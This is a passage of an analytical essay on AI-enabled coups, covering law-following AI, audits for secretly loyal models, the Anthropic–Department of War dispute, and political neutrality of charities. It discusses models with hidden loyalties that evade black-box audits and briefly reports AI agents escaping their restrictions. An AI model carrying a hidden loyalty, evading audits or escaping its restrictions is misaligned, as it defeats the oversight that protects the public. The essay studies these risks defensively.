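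Predicting how courts would rule is little help with rules that never reach court, and O'Keefe and colleagues note that many legal limits on the executive branch never do. The president can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the branch, usually through Justice Department lawyers. If AI systems had to accept these interpretations, a president could remove a legal limit with a memo. If they didn't have to, Congress might be interfering with the president's constitutional authority. O'Keefe and colleagues leave this question for further research, although the answer may determine whether the proposal would stop the kind of president Forethought describes.

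Law-following AI could also give judges too much power, because a single judge's ruling might change how every system behaves. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that randomly chosen panels of judges from around the country hear these disputes first. That would make it harder to win by finding one friendly judge, but a ruler who had packed the highest court could still influence every system at once.

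At the workshop, some scholars worried that AI would enforce minor laws far more strictly than legislators intended. This matters less for preventing coups, because AI systems would only have to be strict about the most important laws, such as the constitution and the laws against violence.

### Finding a hidden loyalty

A secretly loyal system might pretend to follow the law until whoever it really served needed its help. Forethought therefore wants independent auditors to examine a model's internal workings, training data and training code. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that auditors who could only interact with a model mostly missed its secret loyalty, while checks of the training data exposed the examples that had caused it.

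This evidence supports Forethought's demand for deep access, and it suggests that an army relying on tests of the finished product could miss a hidden loyalty. But the evidence is early, and it doesn't show how well auditors would do against a company whose own AI was helping to hide the loyalty.

Companies can also make it harder to insert a loyalty. Forethought suggests that different teams should control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work, and that several people should review the code. A company could take a fingerprint of each finished model, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the model, and store copies of the fingerprint in several safe places. Regular checks against it would reveal later tampering, but not a loyalty inserted before the company took the fingerprint.

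Senior executives can usually reorganise teams and decide what auditors see, so these measures are much more reliable if a law or contract requires them.

### Rules that companies write

AI companies publish documents, often called model specs, that describe how their models should behave. Forethought wants these documents to forbid models from helping with coups, and AI systems that do research to refuse to insert secret loyalties or get around security. Anthropic's constitution for Claude has a similar rule that Claude should refuse to help anyone seize illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks.

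A written rule doesn't guarantee that models will follow it. OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions in 2026, which the company hadn't intended. A plot may also be hard to recognise from a single conversation. Someone who asks a model to find flaws in military software may want to fix them, and planning a lobbying campaign is legal. Forethought therefore recommends that companies keep records and look for suspicious patterns across many conversations, and that several independent groups test whether models can be persuaded to help.

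Technical staff often train models further for research, which can remove the safeguards, so executives might not need to get around them. Forethought suggests that companies require several people to approve any use of a model that lacks safeguards, or avoid making such models.

A company can also put limits in its contracts. Forethought considered contracts between AI companies and governments especially promising, because they are fairly easy to arrange and could let each party veto dangerous projects. Within a year, a dispute between Anthropic and the US government tested this idea.

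### Anthropic and the Department of War

In January 2026 Dario Amodei warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* and called for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI within democracies. His company was already arguing about two such lines with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the defence department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of them, but still refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed kinds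 of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei refused on 26 February and offered to help the department move to another supplier. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company.

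Several agencies began to comply the same day, and others followed within the week. A judge later found the measures unlawful, so this is slightly discouraging evidence about whether officials will refuse illegal orders. But the evidence is weak, because most of the officials were only cancelling software, which would have looked like an ordinary purchasing decision.

Anthropic went to two courts because the government had used two statutes. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it and had not given the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She found no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own model, but accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier. The ruling was a final judgment and vacated the designation, according to a summary by three lawyers (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista,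 2026).

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the government under a 2018 law on supply chain security. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that two of the three judges found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude presented a national security risk. An AI system that had to predict in March whether courts would uphold the government's actions would have faced a question on which judges disagreed.

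On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court rehears the case, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

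### A government without limits, or a company that sets them

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to gain a veto over military operations, and said that "unelected tech executives" should not decide the future of the armed forces. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) made a more moderate version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute. He objected that when the military depends on a supplier, the supplier creates uncertainty by keeping control over lawful uses of its technology.

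An executive who could disable an army's AI during a war would have enormous power over the government. This is a reasonable worry, similar to Forethought's fear of company leaders. A department official said Anthropic had wanted the military to call the company for permission, in real time, before making an exception to one of its limits.

Anthropic had much less control than that suggests. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company couldn't see the department's requests to Claude, and couldn't change or shut down a model after delivering it. Its limits existed only in the contract, so the department could have broken them without the company finding out. Forethought had recommended terms that companies enforce technically, which would protect citizens better but would also make Hegseth's objection much stronger.

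The government also worried that Claude might contain hidden biases or backdoors. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This concern has some merit, because auditors who can only interact with a model often miss a secret loyalty. But it applies to every supplier, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than other models of this kind.

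The opposite fear is that the government will face no limits except those it accepts. If the law doesn't forbid a new kind of mass surveillance, a contract for "all lawful uses" allows it, and so would a law-following AI. A company's refusal may then be one of the few obstacles left. Anthropic's refusal was a small obstacle, because Hegseth could turn to suppliers who, he said, had never raised the same concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon at about the same time as the ban.

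The dispute shows that two of the defences can conflict. Forethought wants armies to buy AI from several suppliers, so that a secret loyalty in one company's systems can't compromise the whole force. But a government with several suppliers can also drop the one that sets the strictest limits on use. Companies could prevent this by agreeing on common limits, though the government would then have more reason to complain that a few executives were setting military policy.

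It would be better for Congress to set limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, because those limits would apply to every supplier and voters could change them through elections. But Congress has been slow to legislate on AI, and a president with enough support there could block or repeal the limits.

### Sharing access, computing power and command

Forethought thinks that how widely an AI should be shared depends on what it can do. AI that is good at political strategy should usually be available to everyone, or at least to all political parties. The people who protect critical systems should get strong hacking tools before anyone else. A company's employees and auditors should have its best AI for research, because they may need it to detect a sophisticated secret loyalty. Few people should have AI that designs weapons, but several government bodies should oversee it.

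Without a legal guarantee, whoever owns the computers could end the sharing. Spreading data centres and chip production across several countries would make it harder for one government to cut everyone off. It would do less to protect people from their own government, since computers in France wouldn't stop an American president who controlled an army of robots.

Forethought proposes that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The limit might have to be very low. If Davidson is right that 10% of a force could be enough when the rest does nothing, five people with equal shares of command would each still control twice that. Ordering the other systems to defend the constitution rather than stand aside would help more.

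Whistleblowers need secure ways to report and protection from retaliation. But these measures only help if someone sees the plot, and an executive who replaces employees with AI also removes potential witnesses. Forethought therefore wants companies to keep employees involved in AI development. It also suggests that AI systems should alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. Such a system might raise false alarms, and one secretly loyal to the plotter wouldn't report them.

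### Could a leader remove the defences?

Forethought gives several reasons to think the defences would help even though powerful people can weaken them. Nobody can remove outside oversight on their own, and people will object more to losing a safeguard that works well and costs little. A leader who never sees a clear opportunity for a coup may never consider one. As long as nobody knows who will have the most powerful AI, even ambitious leaders have a reason to support safeguards against everyone else.

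The Anthropic dispute supports this only in part. The government had to defend its actions publicly and lost in one court, but it banned a company that insisted on limits only three days after Hegseth's ultimatum. Judge Lin's final judgment came six months later. Courts can suspend a government decision sooner, but the D.C. Circuit declined to do so in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In an intelligence explosion, a president might replace much of the government's AI before a court decides whether the first purchase was legal.

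## Can politically neutral organisations oppose AI-enabled authoritarianism?

The people best placed to seize power with AI already govern countries or run AI companies. An organisation can warn about this in general terms without taking sides in party politics. But if a president starts doing what the organisation warned about, it has to either keep quiet or name him, which many of his voters will take as an attack on their party. Most longtermist organisations have legal and cultural reasons to keep quiet.

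### What the law forbids

Many of these organisations are American charities, tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. The Internal Revenue Service's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations* explains that such charities may not take part in any campaign for or against a candidate for public office. A charity that does can lose its tax exemption. According to the Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(3)s and Campaign Activity*, Lyndon Johnson, then a senator, introduced the ban in 1954.

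The ban covers only election campaigns. A charity may criticise a law or a presidential order, and it may lobby for a bill as long as lobbying isn't a substantial part of its work. It may also register voters or hold public forums if it doesn't favour a candidate. The IRS's *Published guidance on political campaign activity of 501(c)(3) organizations* includes a ruling on when a charity may publish the voting records of members of Congress. British charities face a similar rule. The Charity Commission's *Charities and campaigning* (2026) allows them to criticise a party's policies, but not the party itself or a candidate.

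An American charity could lawfully argue that a president's order to put the government's AI under his personal command is dangerous. It would break the rule against intervening in elections if it published the argument a week before an election and told readers to vote accordingly. The Constitution bars Donald Trump from being elected to a third term, so criticising him is probably safer than criticising a president seeking re-election. But a charity could still break the rule by criticising him in order to hurt Republican candidates for Congress.

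Cautious charities stay well within the rule because how it applies depends on circumstances and the penalty is severe. *Advice for EA org staff and EA group organisers interacting*, a guide on the EA Forum, warns that even the phrase "holding elected officials accountable" could imply disapproval of a candidate. People who study AI-enabled coups can hardly avoid such phrases.

### Norms that go further

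The EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, has stricter rules. Under *Politics on the EA Forum*, moderators keep posts for or against a candidate off the front page, along with posts on policies that have little to do with the movement's main causes. People can still read them elsewhere on the site. The moderators do this because partisan arguments polarise a forum and take up its users' attention. They may make exceptions, for example if the candidate of the "Destroy Human Civilization" party were leading the polls in a nuclear-armed country.

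Many members already shared this attitude by 2020. That October, Ian David Moss (2020) wrote in *When does it make sense to support/oppose political candidates on EA grounds?* that he had posted about efforts to help Democrats win. Readers downvoted the post almost to zero within 12 hours, and he removed it.

The movement's most expensive election campaign failed in 2022. Carrick Flynn, who had worked on AI policy and wanted to prevent pandemics, ran for the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Oregon. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and one of effective altruism's largest donors, funded a super PAC that spent more than $10 million supporting Flynn. (A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate with a candidate.) Flynn lost by a wide margin. The blogger Ozy Brennan suggests in *American effective altruists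 should probably donate to political candidates* (Thing of Things, 2025) that the money may have made voters see Flynn as a "crypto candidate" whom Bankman-Fried was forcing on them. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

These events probably strengthened the norm, but they are weak evidence that organisations should stay neutral between parties, because Flynn's main opponents were other Democrats. They are better evidence that voters resent a rich outsider's money, which should worry people who fear that a few rich people will gain control of governments.

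### The case for neutrality

On the day of the 2024 presidential election, Matthew Rendall argued on the EA Forum that one candidate was much better on five issues, including AI and nuclear war. Moderators took the post off the front page a little over an hour later. In *Politics and the EA Forum*, Rendall (2024) asked them to justify this, and dozens of comments followed.

A commenter called Jason gave the most practical reason for the rule: "we have to work with whoever wins". Most partisan posts on the forum would favour the same party, so putting them on the front page would tie the movement to that party. This matters especially for safeguards against a president. If a president vetoes a bill that limits his control of military AI, Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override him. One party rarely has that many seats, so the bill would usually need votes from the president's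 own party. Its members will be much less willing to support a safeguard if they think their opponents invented it.

Neutrality might also stop AI safety from becoming a partisan issue. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The case for being nonpartisan* argues that a cause caught up in a culture war provokes a backlash and loses potential supporters. It argues that advocates should still take strong positions, but without identifying with a political tribe. LintzA's *Politics is an EA blindspot* is mainly about the costs of avoiding politics, but it also mentions the risk of being "canceled by the other side" and concludes that most of the community should stay nonpartisan.

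There is also a case for humility, because people easily accept alarming numbers that fit their fears. *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks* (October 2025), a forum post, first stated that 70% of cases of democratic backsliding end in full autocracy. The author had taken the number from someone billed as an expert and checked it only after publishing. The research had found that about 70% of recent cases were reversed, and the author openly corrected the mistake.

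Rendall replied to his critics that it would be a serious problem if effective altruists couldn't rationally discuss something so important to their goals. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, answered that a subject can be difficult but not impossible to discuss rationally, and that a public forum is a hard place to try. When another commenter, lilly, pointed out that bitter disputes about people within the movement had stayed on the front page, Nanda proposed making those less visible too.

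### The case against silence

When others keep quiet about abuses of power, the people in power benefit most. A government can more easily keep ignoring courts if experts on authoritarian rule treat its actions as too political to discuss. A government that punishes critics also gives neutral organisations another reason to say nothing. The case for political neutrality is therefore weakest in the situation that power concentration researchers fear most.

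An organisation that distributes malaria nets can reasonably leave opposing attacks on the courts to others, but this is much harder for an organisation that wants courts to be able to stop a president who commands an army of robots. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues that AI safety is unavoidably political, but that its advocates should stop commenting publicly on unrelated subjects such as housing policy. That is sensible advice, and it might justify silence about the courts from someone who studies misaligned AI, but not from someone who studies AI-enabled coups, because the independence of courts is part of their subject.

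Alex_Z (2026), who joined anti-fascist protests in Toronto, argued in *Why isn't anti-fascism a bigger topic at EAG events* that people who wait to be certain that authoritarianism has arrived may wait until it is too late. Alex_Z compared creeping authoritarianism to climbing into a cloud. Climbers can see the cloud from below but can't tell which step took them into it. Alex_Z asked readers to decide in advance what specific event would make them act.

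In the replies, an organiser of an unofficial "democracy" event alleged that the Centre for Effective Altruism had allowed no talks or events on democracy at its San Francisco conference in 2026. The commenter said the centre had cited tax law but suspected that the real reason was fear of the Trump administration, though they had also heard from someone at the centre that the decision had more to do with scrambling than strategy. If the allegation is true, the centre applied a stricter rule than the law, which allows such events. It also applied the rule inconsistently, since its New York conference in October 2025 had included a talk on preserving American democracy.

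Organisations that keep quiet may not be much safer. *Are US EAs prepared for democratic backsliding* argues that if the United States stopped being a democracy, there would be little room left to campaign for anything. Its author, who stayed anonymous for fear of the consequences of criticising Trump, thinks AI magnates might get the state to silence people who want to slow them down. Neutral language doesn't prevent attacks. Anthropic objected to two uses of its AI, not to a party, and the government still banned its products. The Center for Reducing Suffering notes that Pete Hegseth has attacked effective altruism by name.

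These are good reasons to speak about specific abuses, but weaker reasons to endorse candidates. A charity can explain why an order is dangerous without telling anyone how to vote.

### How serious is the danger now?

The two sides also disagree about how close the United States is to authoritarian rule. The October 2025 post collected forecasts, including a 25% chance on Metaculus that the country would no longer be a democracy by 2030 and a 3% chance that Trump would stay in power beyond 2028. Two months later, Brennan cited a Metaculus forecast of 10% for the loss of democracy by 2030 and noted that few people had contributed.

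A commenter who had once been the top-ranked trader on Manifold, another prediction site, called the Manifold forecasts in the post very biased. One problem is that people don't like to tie up money for years. Suppose a market gives a coup a 5% chance, and a trader thinks the true chance is 1%. The trader can pay 95 cents for a bet that returns a dollar in four years if there is no coup. That profit is about 1.3% a year, less than a savings account might pay, so traders have little reason to correct the price. Prices can therefore overstate the chance of unlikely disasters.

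*Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline*, a March 2026 follow-up, drew nearly the opposite lesson. The median market had moved by only three percentage points since October, while experts' ratings of American democracy had fallen by 14 points on a 100-point scale. The author concluded that markets shouldn't be treated as a credible counterweight to expert opinion. But the experts were rating how democratic the country was at the time, while the markets were predicting later events. A country's democracy can get noticeably worse without dictatorship becoming 14 percentage points more likely.

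Nobody should be very confident in any of these numbers. Naming observable warning signs is more useful, as Alex_Z suggested. A leading forecaster on Manifold, quoted under the October post, would put the chance of an authoritarian takeover above 5% only after seeing the government openly disobey the Supreme Court, or at the very least abolish the filibuster, the Senate rule that lets a minority block most bills. An organisation concerned with AI could add its own warning signs, such as a government buying AI systems that put one person's orders above the law.

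### Compromises in use

Longtermists have found several ways to work on the problem without joining a party. Longview Philanthropy, for example, excludes proposals that are partisan or aim to influence elections, and asks applicants to consider whether others might politicise their work. But it would fund people to track changes in the relationship between governments and AI companies, "especially when pressure is applied". In 2026 that work would have to cover the Trump administration's pressure on Anthropic. Longview's rule therefore lets grantees criticise a government's actions but not campaign to replace it.

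Another compromise is to choose milder words, as 80,000 Hours did when it replaced "power grabs" with "power concentration". It admits in a footnote that the line between ordinary democratic backsliding and an executive coup is "blurry and political". The milder phrase lets the organisation avoid deciding which side of that line a real government is on. The disadvantage is that "power concentration", unlike "power grab", sounds like something that happens without anyone doing it.

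Fictional scenarios have a similar advantage. Readers of any party can consider the story of Apex AI without having to defend their own leaders. But in that story executives take control, so readers who know only that one could easily overlook the danger from presidents. Forethought's story of the popular president is a better guide to that danger, and it doesn't name anyone either.

Some organisations work on democracy directly. According to the forum's page on *Safeguarding liberal democracy*, 80,000 Hours rated the problem a "potential highest priority" in June 2022. Power for Democracies, a nonpartisan group, evaluates pro-democracy organisations and recommends some of them to donors, who can then fund the defence of courts and elections without supporting a candidate. Samy Sekar (2026) described the group's first major project in *What I Learned Trying to Find the Most Effective Democracy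 Charities*.

People who do want to influence elections can use separate political committees, which became a major source of money in the 2026 midterm campaign. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future, a super PAC opposed to most AI regulation, started with more than $100 million but had spent only $28.4 million by mid-October. Public First, a pro-safety group backed by Anthropic, gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a Californian Democrat. Tomorrow Together announced $4 million of spending, and Guardrails Alliance spent $1.2 million against candidates whom Leading the Future supported.

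This division lets charities stay neutral while other groups take political risks. But outsiders may see little difference between a charity and a committee if the same donors fund both. The committees also campaign mainly for AI regulation, and a politician who supports safety tests might still want an army that obeys only the president. And when an AI company helps elect the people who will regulate it, it gains the kind of influence that power concentration researchers worry about, even if it supports good rules.

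Partisanship has hurt the other side too. Hashim and Irwin think Leading the Future attracted donors from both parties and then alienated some of them with partisan moves.

Individuals can divide the work too. Brennan recommends giving directly to candidates, mostly Democrats, to protect American democracy. But Brennan advises anyone willing and able to work in the Trump administration to do so, because officials can refuse to help with abuses, and not to donate, because donations are public.

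### Can a rule be neutral?

A neutral safeguard has to apply to both parties and to companies. An argument in the comments on Brennan's post suggests a test. Brennan accused Trump of breaking the law to avoid spending money that Congress had allocated, and a commenter replied that Joe Biden had broken the law to avoid collecting debts from former students. Suppose AI systems handled all these payments and had to refuse any order that would probably be illegal or would break the organisation's own binding rules. They would also have to report the order to whoever can overrule the person who gave it.

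| Who gives the order | Order | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| A Republican president | Withhold money that Congress has told the government to spend | Congress |
| A Democratic president | Stop collecting debts that the law requires borrowers to pay | Congress |
| An AI company's chief executive | Secretly give a private project a tenth of the company's computing power, without the board's required approval | The board and outside auditors |

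The rule works the same way in each case and doesn't require anyone to decide whether cancelling student debt is a good idea. So a neutral rule is possible, although people would still argue about which orders are illegal.

Some people would object to the rule itself. The same commenter was horrified that officials could use the government's power without answering to voters, and thought they should obey the president because voters elected him. Someone with this view might welcome obedient AI as a way to make the government more democratic. But a president's authority over officials doesn't put him above Congress or the courts. The rule lets him direct AI systems as he likes within the law, so people who want a strong president could accept it. Like any law-following AI, though, the systems wouldn't stop orders that are terrible but legal.

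A watchdog that applies the rule neutrally can still look biased. Suppose one government gives nine illegal orders and the next gives one. If the watchdog reports all ten, it will look biased against the first government. If it reports one from each, it will look balanced but hide most of the abuses. The better policy is to publish the criteria in advance, apply them to every government and accept the uneven result.

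A charity may also be tempted to focus on companies, since tax law doesn't stop it from criticising a chief executive and doing so won't offend voters. But if nonplus is right that most of the risk comes from heads of government, a charity that avoided naming politicians would say least about the main source of risk.
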